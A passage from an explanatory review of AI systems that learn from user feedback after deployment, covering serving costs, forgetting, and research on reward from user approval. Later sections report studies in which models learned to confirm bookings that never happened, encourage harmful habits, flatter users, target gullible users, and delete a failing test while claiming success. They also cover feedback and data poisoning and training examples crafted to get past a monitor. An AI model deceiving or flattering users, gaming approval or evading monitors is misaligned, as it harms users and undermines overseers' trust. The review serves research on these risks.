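S-LoRA slowed by only about 5% when the number of adapters rose from 5 to 2,000. But this result depends on how many adapters are active at once, because unused adapters take no GPU time. In-conversation updates are a less favourable case, since every conversation with a rejection needs its own adapter.

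*LoRazor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how the number of active adapters affects generation speed on Nvidia H100 GPUs. When the number of different adapters in a batch of 256 requests increased from 8 to 128, the time per token rose from 21.9 to 48.8 milliseconds for Llama-3.2-3B and from 35.7 to 80.0 milliseconds for Mistral-7B. A Mistral user would see about 12 tokens a second instead of 28.

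Much of the slowdown is avoidable. For each adapter, the standard software sets aside enough work for the full batch, even if only two requests use that adapter. LoRazor fixes this, which more than doubled the number of requests the system could handle. It also switches an adapter off partway through an answer when it predicts that the base model can finish alone. With both changes, LoRazor handled up to 3.02 times as many requests as vLLM, and accuracy fell by 1.82 percentage points on average.

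Switching an adapter off early could undo a correction. In the Seaborn example, the plotting call may come near the end of a long script, when the adapter that discourages `bw_adjust` might no longer be active.

*InfiniLoRA* (2026) moves adapters to separate GPUs. In its simplest form, this design raised the 95th-percentile wait for the first token from 0.78 to 0.99 seconds, and the system needed further changes to make the separation worthwhile. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) found that adapters of different sizes slow each other down when they share a server.

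ROSA's adapters avoid some of these problems because they are all the same size, about 0.3 MB for Qwen3-8B, and change one layer instead of every layer. They should therefore take fewer resources to serve than the adapters in these tests, which did not change during a conversation.

For a provider, the update itself is the larger cost. An A100 running S-LoRA could complete more than 200 requests in the 28 seconds ROSA takes for one update, though the comparison is rough because the models and test conditions differ. The provider could run updates on separate GPUs, as Motif 3 does with training, but it would have to copy the internal states there or process the conversation a second time.

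### A 200-token correction over 50 turns

Suppose a user writes a 200-token correction that stays relevant for 50 turns. The example below compares the GPU time for carrying this text with the time for one weight update, under these assumptions:

- The model is Qwen3-8B. It needs 16 billion operations to read one token, and each answer is 1,000 tokens long.
- The GPU performs 100 trillion useful operations and reads 3,000 GB from memory each second.
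- A cached token takes up 147 KB, so the correction takes up 29.5 MB. The GPU reads this again for every token it writes.
- One update takes the measured 28.4 seconds and has the GPU to itself.
- The update works the first time, replaces the text completely and lasts for all 50 turns.

Reading the correction requires 200 × 16 billion operations, which take 0.032 seconds. Using it from the cache while writing one answer requires reading 29.5 MB from memory 1,000 times, which takes about 0.01 seconds.

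| Method | GPU time over 50 turns | Turns before one update is cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Text, read again on every turn | 2.1 s | About 680 |
| Text, kept in the cache | 0.5 s | About 2,900 |
| One weight update | 28.4 s | – |

At the measured speed, the update takes about 14 times as much compute as rereading the text and more than 50 times as much as keeping it in the cache. A better implementation could reverse this. If an update took less than half a second, it would take less compute than keeping the text in the cache over 50 turns.

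Caching also saves money for customers who pay by the token. Without a discount, they pay for 10,000 tokens when the model reads the correction 50 times. If cached text is assumed to cost one-tenth of the normal price, the same readings would cost the same as 1,180 tokens at the normal price.

The assumption that the update replaces the text favors weight updates. ROSA keeps the conversation text, so the update removes no tokens from it. ROSA can save computing time only by shortening the answers or the conversation. With Qwen3-8B, an update takes almost as long as an answer, so if answers stay the same length, each update would have to save about 0.9 turns to make up for the time it takes.

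In the MATH tests in *Words & Weights*, ROSA cut the average conversation from 7.2 turns to 6.3 and made about 5.3 updates per conversation, so each update saved only about 0.17 turns. The updates increased computing time overall, but the model solved more problems. These figures don't include the user's time, though, and each turn saved also spares the user from reading and replying to another wrong answer.

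## What happens when updates are kept for weeks

A weight update takes the same compute to produce whether the system keeps it for one problem or for a year, so keeping it longer can reduce the compute needed per conversation. Its errors can then affect more conversations too. In ROSA's main tests, a bad update lasts only until the end of the current problem. If the system keeps a bad update, the altered model writes the next day's answers, and the system may then train on those.

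Small errors can compound in this way. Suppose a system trains every night on the answers that a judge accepted during the day, and the judge accepts half of the good answers and a tenth of the bad ones. If the model answers correctly with probability *s*, the share of bad answers among its lessons is

0.1(1 − *s*) / [0.5*s* + 0.1(1 − *s*)].

When a model answers correctly 60% of the time, 12% of its updates come from wrong answers. If its accuracy falls to 20%, that share rises to 44% with the same judge, and those updates may lower its accuracy further.

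Correct lessons can also cause catastrophic forgetting, where a model loses abilities it already has when it trains on something new. Different skills share many weights, so a change that helps with one can harm another. A model that trains every night on one user's Python questions could get worse at French.

### ROSA beyond a single problem

Wei and colleagues found that ten ROSA updates in a row left Qwen3-0.6B's MMLU score almost unchanged. The model's perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how poorly it predicts the next word, also barely changed, rising from 18.2037 to 18.2045. But a user who rejects ten answers a day would reach ten updates on the first day, so this test doesn't cover weeks of use.

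The test can't show what a thousand updates would do. After ten updates, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.001, and for small changes it grows with the square of the total weight change. By that formula, a thousand updates would bring the divergence to about 0.1 if they pointed in unrelated directions, or about 10 if they all pointed the same way. The approximation is far outside its valid range at 10, but the model would certainly be very different.

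Wei and colleagues also argue that ROSA's KL penalty ties the model to its original behaviour, but this is true only of the first update, because the penalty measures the distance from the previous turn's policy. Each later update has a new reference point, so many small steps can add up to a large distance.

A second experiment did keep the updates, but on BigCodeBench-Hard this raised Qwen3-8B's success rate only from 14% to 16%, a gain of about three of the benchmark's 148 tasks. The 19% mentioned earlier came from learning from successes as well as failures. Wei and colleagues say the experiment does not establish long-term retention. The model also learned from a reliable signal, whereas a system that learns from users for weeks would have to cope with wrong feedback.

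### A small model that trains every night

The longest test of such a system comes from Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, a November study with 127 separate runs, which the paper calls lives. They lasted between 14 days and a year of simulated time. Each day followed the same routine:

1. The model attempts 30 tasks, and a simulated user reacts to each attempt in words.
2. A judge decides which attempts become lessons.
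3. At night, the system trains a LoRA adapter on the lessons. It also uses replay, which means training again on stored examples from earlier days, here the 150 most recent.
4. The next day begins with the new adapter. At regular intervals, usually every morning on WebShop, the model takes an exam on tasks that it never trains on.

Most runs used a small version of WebShop, a simulated online shop, with 1,000 products. The model reads a request, searches the shop and buys something, and the score reflects how well the purchase matches the request. The model being trained was Qwen3-0.6B. Kongsilp compared five judges. The table gives the average exam score out of 100 after two weeks for the first four judges, and for a model that never trained.

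| Judge | What it uses | Score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | The shop's own score for the purchase | 63 |
| Stated verdict | The kind of reaction the simulated user chose, read without error | 42 |
| Self-judging | The model's review of its own attempt | 27 |
| Self-judging with feedback | The same review, plus the user's words | 23 |
| Feedback reader | A separate, frozen model's reading of the user's reaction | Tested later |
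| No training | – | 14 |

When the true outcome served as the judge, the score rose from about 13 to 62 within a week and stayed there. One run lasted a year and ended at 61. Nightly training on a narrow task therefore doesn't have to ruin performance on it.

Self-judging looked almost as good at first. After a week, these runs averaged 55 without the user's words and 45 with them. By the end of the second week, all nine had fallen below their first-week scores, a decline that a seven-day test would have missed.

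More time did not help. In five new year-long runs, Kongsilp had the model judge itself using the user's words. Scores peaked at 52 around day 6, were back at their starting level of 15 by day 14, and averaged 5 at the end, with three runs at zero. The training loop always continued from the newest adapter, even after a bad exam.

The exam scores are a poor measure of shopping skill, because the entire gain came from finishing purchases more often. Before training, the model bought something on only 19% of the tasks, usually running out of steps on the rest, and its purchases scored 67 on average. After two weeks with the true outcome as judge, it bought something on 99% of tasks, and its purchases averaged 63. Multiplying the two figures gives an overall score of about 13 before training and 62 after. In the runs that collapsed, the model bought something on only 4% of tasks.

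### Learning from a polite customer

A model that grades its own work can lower its standards as it changes. Kongsilp's alternative is a second small model that reads only the request and the user's reaction, and never changes during a run. It can therefore make mistakes, but training the first model can't alter its standards. Kongsilp built three versions:

| Version | How it reads a reaction | Simulated user | Scores on day 14 |
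|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scores satisfaction, based on labels from one dataset | Reacts plainly to the outcome | Four runs at 34–59, one at 6 |
| 2 | Scores satisfaction, based on a larger model's labels | May be polite, vague or silent | Two runs at 55 and 57, three at 0–3 |
| 3 | First asks whether the reaction is a clear verdict, then scores it | The same as for version 2 | Four runs at 53–60, one at 0 |

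The three failed runs with the second version collapsed after a single night. In one of them, a shopper wanted men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60, and the model bought nothing. The shopper wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me" and left. The reader gave this message the highest score with 92% confidence, so the model learned from the failed attempt. Each of the three runs learned from between one and three such goodbyes on the first night.

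The first nights matter so much because one bad lesson could be a large part of the training. With the feedback reader as judge, a run had zero to six lessons on its first night. Across all three versions, seven of the 20 runs learned from a failed attempt on their first night, and six of those seven ended between 0 and 3. Of the other 13, one never learned anything and ended below 28, and the other 12 ended at 28 or higher.

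The third version was built to avoid this mistake. On 2,622 recorded reactions, it mistook 1.0% of polite complaints and goodbyes for success, compared with 15.8% for the second version. It also counted fewer plain acceptances as success, 59% instead of 70%. A larger reader might not solve the problem. Qwen3-32B, which supplied the labels, classified half of the politely unhappy reactions and half of the sarcastic ones as approval, although it had generated them.

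Over two weeks, runs with a larger share of failed attempts among their lessons tended to have lower final scores (rank correlation −0.81 across 97 runs). Kongsilp points out that this is partly circular, because a collapsed model has only failures to learn from. Comparing the first nights gives stronger evidence, since all the runs started from about the same level. These users were honest, but a malicious user could deliberately praise the model's failures.

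### Clean lessons that stop working

Kongsilp continued the runs with the third reader for 60 days. Scores in the four good runs fell from 53–60 on day 14 to 36–44 on day 30 and 9–22 on day 60, although only 2% to 10% of the lessons in those runs were failed attempts. With the true outcome as judge, the score was still 62.

These runs had about two lessons a day, compared with about 20 in the runs judged by the true outcome. Kongsilp does not settle on a cause for the decline. Having few lessons may not fully explain it, because some runs with the first reader learned from even fewer and kept their gains for two weeks.

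Repetition is one possible explanation for the decline. The stored examples amount to 40 to 50 lessons. At 20 a day, new lessons replace the old ones in two or three days, but at two a day a lesson can stay in the training set for more than three weeks. The adapter may then overfit to a few old purchases, which would be consistent with the decline coming after the second week. Kongsilp proposes limiting the true-outcome judge to two lessons a day, which would show whether the decline also occurs when lessons are scarce but all correct.

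### A customer who cannot see the result

In WebShop, the simulated user knows whether the purchase was right, but customers often don't. In τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, the agent changes bookings, orders and phone plans in a database that the customer never sees. Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the customer, and each run lasted 30 days. The table shows the percentage of exam tasks completed on the first and last day. The model practised airline and retail tasks but never telecom.

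| Model and judge | Airline | Retail | Telecom | Lessons that had really succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, true outcome | 28 → 35 | 11 → 6 | 32 → 10 | 100% |
| 1.7B, third reader | 25 → 2 | 11 → 3 | 33 → 8 | 20% |
| 0.6B, true outcome | 32 → 32 | 5 → 5 | 32 → 12 | 100% |
| 0.6B, third reader | 35 → 35 | 5 → 5 | 31 → 17 | 20% |

The reader interpreted the customers' replies correctly, but 80% of its lessons came from failures for which customers had sincerely thanked the agent. One customer asked to cancel all upcoming flights, the agent did not complete the task, and the customer replied in French that everything was perfect. Interpreting replies more accurately can't fix this, because customers can't report failures they don't know about. A system could instead wait for later evidence, such as a returned product or a second request for the same cancellation.

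When the small models learned only from real successes, about three quarters of the lessons came from airline tasks, where these models succeed most often, and telecom scores fell in all six runs. The drop looks like forgetting, but the exams were small, and changes of less than ten points are within the noise. Kongsilp also didn't run an untrained model over the same 30 days, so there is no direct control for the decline.

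The study has other limits. Its models had only 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters, far fewer than commercial assistants, and a larger model may judge itself better. All the users were simulated. Kongsilp wrote the WebShop user, and the labelling guide for the third reader contains an example almost identical to the goodbye that had misled the second. On WebShop, with every judge except the true outcome, the model got one retry after a rejection and also trained on pairs of failed and successful attempts. This extra training may have caused some of self-judging's decline.

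The results are still a serious warning about systems that update themselves without supervision, because a few sincere compliments were enough to ruin a run. They don't show whether a large model would decline, or how quickly.

### Replay and frozen adapters

Every run in Kongsilp's study used replay, so the study doesn't measure how much replay helped. Most runs without access to the true outcome declined despite it. Replay also preserves bad lessons. The run with the third reader that collapsed on the first night stayed at zero for all 60 days while it kept training on those lessons. Choosing stored examples evenly from different skills might have protected the telecom scores, but Kongsilp did not test this.

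Another remedy is to protect old learning by freezing it. Kongsilp compared four designs on self-judging runs. One trained a single adapter throughout, and another halved the learning rate every four days. The other two added a new adapter every two days and froze the earlier ones. In one of these, the new adapters stayed the same size, and in the other they shrank. All four designs averaged between 46 and 53 after one week and between 26 and 38 after two. Even the best lost more than a quarter of its peak score. Freezing an adapter prevents later training from overwriting it, but it also preserves any mistakes the adapter has learned, and new adapters can still change what the model does.

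### Small changes to the weights and to the behaviour

Wei and colleagues say ROSA guards against forgetting partly by changing only a tiny share of the model's parameters. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested whether the size of a weight change predicts how much a model forgets. They used an image model small enough to train many times. They first trained it to recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing. They then trained it only to tell even digits from odd ones, and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing.

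The KL divergence between the old and new policies explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, even though the researchers calculated it only on the new task. Three measures of the weight change explained between 34% and 58%. For language models, KL divergence explained 71%. A developer could therefore use it to monitor the risk of forgetting without testing every skill the model had before.

Earlier research had suggested that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it leaves most weights unchanged. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the weights stayed unchanged because of rounding. Their training software stored weights with only two or three significant digits, so very small changes were rounded away. In a more precise format, nearly all the weights changed and the model performed just as well. Changing only a few weights therefore doesn't guarantee less forgetting. ROSA's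 ten updates are reassuring mainly because the KL divergence stayed low.

These results support limiting the KL divergence from the original model. But the researchers did not compare training with and without an explicit KL penalty, so the results don't show how much forgetting a penalty would prevent. Too strong a penalty also limits useful learning.

### Why learning from its own answers can help a model remember

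Reinforcement learning can keep a model close to the original even without a penalty for moving away from it. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, rewarding only success. As the model improved on the new task, its scores on older benchmarks stayed almost the same. With supervised fine-tuning, the model reached similar scores on the new tasks but lost much more of its old ability.

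The explanation is that a question often has several good answers. Suppose a model gives one correct answer with probability 0.3, another with probability 0.1, and wrong answers the rest of the time. Keeping only its correct answers, in the same proportions, leads to probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. The divergence from the original is

0.75 · ln(0.75/0.3) + 0.25 · ln(0.25/0.1) ≈ 0.92.

If a human expert's examples all use the second answer, supervised training pushes its probability from 0.1 towards 1. The divergence is then ln(1/0.1) ≈ 2.30, although both models are now always right. On-policy learning, in which the model learns from its own answers, favours the solution closer to the original model.

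Unlike ordinary supervised training, reinforcement learning also makes wrong answers less likely. To see which difference mattered, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry questions. The model forgot less with the two methods that used its own answers, whether or not they also used wrong ones. In the digit experiment, supervised training did better than reinforcement learning when the researchers chose the correct labels closest to the model's existing behaviour. The choice of training answers therefore matters more than the algorithm.

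ROSA also trains on the model's own answers, which should help. Kongsilp's loop did too, but telecom scores still fell even when every lesson was correct. One difference is that the loop trains again on stored answers from earlier days, while reinforcement learning keeps generating new ones. On-policy learning also doesn't protect against a judge that accepts failures, because the model's own wrong answers are close to its existing behaviour too.

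### The dispute over self-distillation

Self-distillation is meant to provide the same benefit when there is no reward. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher an expert's answer as an example, then trained the student to match the teacher's probabilities on the student's own attempts. With the expert's answer in its context, Qwen2.5-7B diverged from the original model by 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model trained to copy such answers.

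They then trained one model on chemistry, software tools and medicine in turn. With self-distillation, it learned each skill and kept the earlier ones. With ordinary supervised training, its performance on a skill fell as soon as it began the next. In another test, the model had to learn about natural disasters from 2025 that its original training did not cover:

| Method | All details correct | Correct on indirect questions |
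|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| Original model with the right article in its context | 91% | 100% |

The model could recall the new facts from its weights almost as well as it could use them from the text, at least when the teacher had both the article and a correct answer. The method took about four times as long as supervised training. It also did worse than supervised training on a 3-billion-parameter model, which was too weak at learning from an example in its context. The method still caused some forgetting, and the researchers leave noisy examples and user conversations to future work.

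The method is also sensitive to how the teacher changes. A frozen teacher was stable but limited the student's improvement. When the current student served as its own teacher, small random changes compounded and training broke down. The best compromise was a teacher whose weights followed a moving average of the student's.

Researchers disagree about how far the benefit extends. The SDPO paper, *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, reported a better balance between learning and forgetting than with the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO. But in *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained models on a series of tasks and found that SDPO caused more forgetting than GRPO and sometimes collapsed, partly because the teacher and the student reinforced each other's errors. Wang and colleagues recommend self-distillation only when the teacher is stable and its judgement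 of individual tokens is reliable. A deployed system that learns from users would often not meet the second condition. *iSDFT* (2026), which proposes another version of the method, also cites several studies in which self-distillation harmed reasoning or earlier abilities.

*Privileged Context as Drift in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) examines the extra information given to the teacher as a source of drift. The teacher starts as a copy of the student, so this information causes all the differences between their initial outputs. A one-sided set of user corrections would therefore shift the student in the same direction every night.

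Even the general advantage of on-policy learning is in doubt. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) studied distillation, in which weaker models learn from stronger ones, and varied the source of the answers separately from the learning rate and the direction of the KL divergence. Using the student's own answers had no consistent effect on forgetting. This does not directly contradict the results for reinforcement learning, but it suggests that the benefit attributed to on-policy learning in some earlier comparisons may have come from other settings. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the findings. It predicts that mild supervised training can be safe when the examples suit the model, and that forgetting appears when the training is intense or the examples are too unlike what the model would produce.

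### Keeping feedback as text for longer

A system can also keep feedback for weeks without changing any weights, by storing it as text. *MemoryBench* (Ai, Tang and colleagues, 2025; ICML 2026) compared several ways to do this, using 11 datasets of everyday, academic and legal tasks. A language model plays the user and comments on the system's answers to the training tasks, and the researchers then test the system on new tasks.

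The simplest method stores old conversations and retrieves those that share words or meaning with the new task. None of the three specialised memory systems, A-Mem, Mem0 and MemoryOS, did consistently better. These systems work well when the answer is somewhere in a long conversation, but they treat feedback as just another fact to look up. MemoryOS also took 15 to 21 seconds to store the material for each case, compared with about half a second or less for simple retrieval.

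Ai and colleagues also compared text memory with training a LoRA adapter for Qwen3-8B on answers that the simulated user had liked or copied. The table gives the combined scores, from 0 to 100, including the best result from each group of text methods.

| Method | Academic, likes | Academic, copies | Legal, likes | Legal, copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 71.5 | 71.5 | 46.4 | 46.4 |
| Trained adapter | 71.9 | 71.4 | 48.3 | 48.2 |
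| Simple retrieval | 69.5 | 69.4 | 50.2 | 48.5 |
| Specialised memory system | 71.1 | 68.6 | 48.9 | 46.2 |

Training never did much harm, while retrieval gave the best results on legal tasks but worsened results on academic ones. Ai and colleagues suggest that irrelevant memories in the context can make answers worse. The differences are small, and choosing the best of several text methods after seeing the test results slightly favours those methods. The adapter was trained only once, on 84 to 737 answers, so its results don't show what repeated updates would do.

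Text memory was not stable over time either. When the researchers added conversations in batches of 100, scores rose and fell considerably, especially on academic and legal tasks. Unreliable feedback can also harm a system whose weights never change. In another test, the researchers added random errors to the satisfaction scores on which the simulated user's likes were based. With more errors, A-Mem and one of the retrieval methods did clearly worse on legal tasks, while another retrieval method declined only slightly.

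## What a model learns when users set the reward

Feedback can contain random errors, but even a reaction that the software interprets correctly can train the model to behave badly, because people sometimes approve of answers that harm them.

Suppose an assistant tries to book a flight and the booking system returns an error that the user can't see. The assistant reports the failure with probability 0.9 and writes "Your flight is booked" with probability 0.1. The user is annoyed and rejects the honest report. With ROSA's target policy and β = 1, repeated rejections change the probabilities like this:

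| | Honest report | False confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| After one rejection | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| After two rejections | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| After three rejections | 0.31 | 0.69 |

The user accepts the false confirmation, so the conversation ends as a success and the algorithm has worked as designed. Each update would even count as progress under ROSA's improvement theorem, because the theorem measures the distance to a policy the user would accept, and this user would accept a policy that gives a false confirmation.

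In Kongsilp's customer-service runs, the model learned from failures that customers had politely thanked it for, but it had not learned to seek thanks. Longer training on approval can make false reports more common.

### False confirmations and gullible users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, gave an early demonstration. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and repeated one cycle. The model talked to simulated users, who gave each conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Training made the approved replies more probable and the others less probable, and the new version held the next round of conversations. The conversations lasted one or two turns and began from about 128,000 different openings in four settings:

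| Setting | Why the simulated users approved | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | They wanted support for a harmful habit | Encourage the habit |
| Booking a ticket | They could not see that the booking had failed | Confirm bookings that did not exist, or talk users out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | In the simulation, the harmful choice led to a good experience | Leave out the risks |
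| Political questions | They liked agreement | Agree with extreme views |

The original model had almost always behaved acceptably, except in some conversations about risky choices. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few cycles and grew more extreme. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters developed it too.

Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mix of users, only some of whom rewarded encouragement for a harmful habit. Each conversation included a short description of the user. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from these descriptions, and it gave everyone else appropriate advice. This also happened when the descriptions did not say that these users were gullible.

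Such a small group is enough because a model gets the most reward by treating that group differently. Suppose the 2% give +1 for encouragement and −1 for candour, and everyone else does the opposite. A model that is candid with all users gets an average reward of 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96, one that encourages all users gets −0.96, and one that gives each group the response it prefers gets 1.00. That is only 0.04 more than candour with everyone, but the reward includes no penalty for treating the groups differently.

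Ordinary tests barely detected the change. Scores on two benchmarks for sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them regardless of the facts) and one for toxicity often stayed the same even when all users rewarded harmful replies, and showed no difference when only 2% did. The model's written reasoning was also little help in detecting the change, because the model usually justified its harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being.

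Williams and colleagues used language models to play all the users and designed the feedback to reward harm. They describe the setting with risky choices as unrealistic. The experiment shows what training can do with such feedback, but not how many real people give it. The researchers give plausible reasons why some people would: enjoying validation, judging a reply before its consequences are clear, being unable to see what the assistant did, or wanting to make the model worse.

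False reports of success occur in real use. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study for the research organisation Transluce, Selena Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 sessions with coding agents and found severe cases in about 2%. One agent said it had converted a set of tests, but it had deleted one that it could not get to work. The sessions do not show whether training on user approval caused any of this.

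### When the model cannot tell users apart

Targeting requires some clue to what each user wants. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, studied what happens without one. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO to comfort simulated users, using the users' emotional reactions as the reward. Some of these users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. The researchers varied the share of these users from 0% to 50%, then tested the model on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged half of the posters to be at fault.

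The original model told 34% of the at-fault posters that they were not in the wrong, without naming any fault. Training without validation-seeking users left this figure at 34% to 36%. When training included these users, the figure rose 3 to 4 percentage points for every 10-point increase in their share.

The model could still tell the two kinds of poster apart about as well as before, but one group's wish for comfort had made it more likely to side with everyone, including people who wrote that they wanted to hear if they were wrong. Siding with at-fault posters rose by about 11 points when they asked for honesty and by about 13 when they made no request.

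When the model could read each user's goal during training, it mostly targeted users according to that goal, as in the earlier study. It sided with at least 96% of the posters who asked for validation, whether or not they were at fault, and was usually stricter with others than the original model was. Hiding users' goals therefore harms more people, though each of them less, rather than preventing the harm.

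Zhang and colleagues tried replacing the emotional reaction with a supposedly neutral judge, another model that rated the whole dialogue, but this did not solve the problem. The judge was not told what the user wanted, and its instructions did not mention agreement. When the share of validation-seekers rose from zero to 50%, endorsement of at-fault posters who asked for honesty still rose 13 points, compared with 17 under the original reward. The judge could read the user's reactions and probably inferred the preference for validation from them.

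*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benade and Procaccia, 2026) gives a general explanation that fits these results. If agreement earns more reward than correction on average, training a model more strongly to earn reward also trains it more strongly to agree. The experiment by Zhang and colleagues is narrower than this theory because it used simulated users and small models. One Llama model also became somewhat more agreeable even without validation-seekers in its training.

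### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Soon after the study by Williams and colleagues, on 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says these ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but can favour agreeable answers. Its early assessment was that the new reward and other changes, including changes to memory and data freshness, had together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

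An extra reward for approval can change which answer gets the higher total reward, even when each answer's scores stay the same. In an invented example, a candid answer scores 0.8 on quality and 0.4 on approval, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If quality counts for 80% of the reward and approval for the rest, the candid answer wins by 0.72 to 0.66. If quality counts for 60%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.64.

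Users' approval also influenced the decision to release the model. OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. Users' approval is a poor test of what else a model has learned if it has learned to please them.

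On the Sunday after the release, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the text given to the model before each conversation. This quickly reduced much of the harm, and the company began restoring the old weights the next day. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the problem on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to prioritize long-term satisfaction more.

Neither post gives measurements, and several things changed at once, so it's unclear how much of the flattery came from the ratings. Still, a large company released the model to the public despite having several layers of testing.

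### Votes cast to do harm

Most users who reward flattery are sincere. Other users may vote dishonestly to change what a model tells people, a practice researchers call feedback poisoning. They do not need access to the company's computers, because the company collects their votes and trains the model on them.

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one ordinary user could plant false information in a shared model. The simulated attacker could only write prompts and rate the model's replies. The researchers mixed these ratings with ordinary feedback, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the combined data, and then asked it normal questions.

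In the main tests, 200 of the 2,000 ratings came from the attacker:

| What the attacker promoted | Type of question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| An animal that does not exist | Choice between two answers | 5% | up to 65% |
| False financial news | Choice between two answers | 34% | 81% |
| Code with a security flaw | Choice between two answers | Not given | 53% |
| Code with a security flaw | Open-ended request | Not given | 60% |

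The figures show how often the model gave the answer the attacker wanted. Its score on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed, so a developer who checked only that score would have noticed nothing.

Planting facts was much harder when the model had to write its own answer. With 200 hostile ratings, it went back to what it had learned in its original training. It repeated the false claims in 16% of open-ended answers when the attacker supplied 5,000 of 10,000 ratings, far more than one person could expect to contribute to a popular service. The insecure code probably spread more easily because the model already knew how to write it, and the ratings only had to make it more common. Hillel and colleagues tested small open models, and commercial systems may have defences that these lack.

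Having many honest users protects a model less than one might expect. With 100 hostile ratings and 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. Averaging reduces the effect of random mistakes, such as a user misreading a correct answer, because these push the model in different directions. An attacker's votes all push in the same direction, and most honest votes don't counter them because they concern other subjects.

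A similar result holds for the documents used to first train a model. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 hostile documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, however much clean data they used. The number of hostile examples may therefore matter more than their share of the data, which calls into question the usual assumption that an attacker must control a certain percentage.

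### Why screening the training data is not enough

One defence is to check each conversation and discard the bad ones before training. Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini do this, with several sets of instructions. It often reduced the harm, but in the booking experiment the model stopped confirming bookings that did not exist and instead learned to discourage people from travelling, for example by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in bad weather.

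The filter removed replies it flagged as harmful, and training then rewarded the remaining replies that users approved of. In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught most of the clear cases, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. Adding standard safety data did not help much either, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data. It did improve the model's benchmark scores, which made the harmful behaviour harder to detect.

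In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026), Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic tested screening of training data against a deliberate opponent. They had Claude write examples intended to make a small experimental model misaligned, meaning that it would pursue or support harmful ends. The examples had to pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production. Claude could practise against this monitor, and after enough attempts it succeeded, mostly with fiction and role-play.

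The test favoured the attacker, because an ordinary user can't practise against a company's private monitor as the attacker did. Anthropic also has other defences, and it never deployed the resulting models. But a developer can't assume a conversation is safe to train on just because a monitor doesn't flag it.

Even a perfect check of each example would miss some problems, because the effect of an example depends on the rest of the data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German words, and a second copy trained on them never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without those instructions. After training on the mixture, the model answered in German 72% of the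 time when an ordinary question mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

In the first set of lists, the name and the task always appear together, so the data do not show which one goes with German. Training attributes the trait mostly to the task, and it doesn't appear in normal conversation. The added lists contain the same task without the trait, which leaves the name as the better explanation. Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple model, in which the share of the trait that gets through is

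*L* = 1 / [1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* · *n*_c)].

Here *n*ₚ is the number of poisoned examples, *n*_c is the number of clean ones, and *q* measures how similar the two kinds of task are, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* represent how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the name, respectively. With the paper's values of *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give *L* ≈ 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean lists raises *L* to 0.76 if *q* = 1 but leaves it at 0.03 if *q* = 0. The researchers chose the constants to illustrate the pattern, so the closeness of 0.76 to 72% is not evidence that the formula is right.

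The effect also appeared with harmful behaviour. In this experiment, the poisoned examples showed an assistant cheating on a task's criteria, under a prompt that told it to care only about passing. Under that prompt, a model trained on these examples alone gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. When four fifths of the examples were clean answers to similar tasks, the figure rose to 15.7%. Under a normal prompt, the model trained on this mixture gave misaligned answers only 4.5% of the time, so an ordinary test would have missed the change. Using mathematics problems as the clean data did not strengthen the effect.

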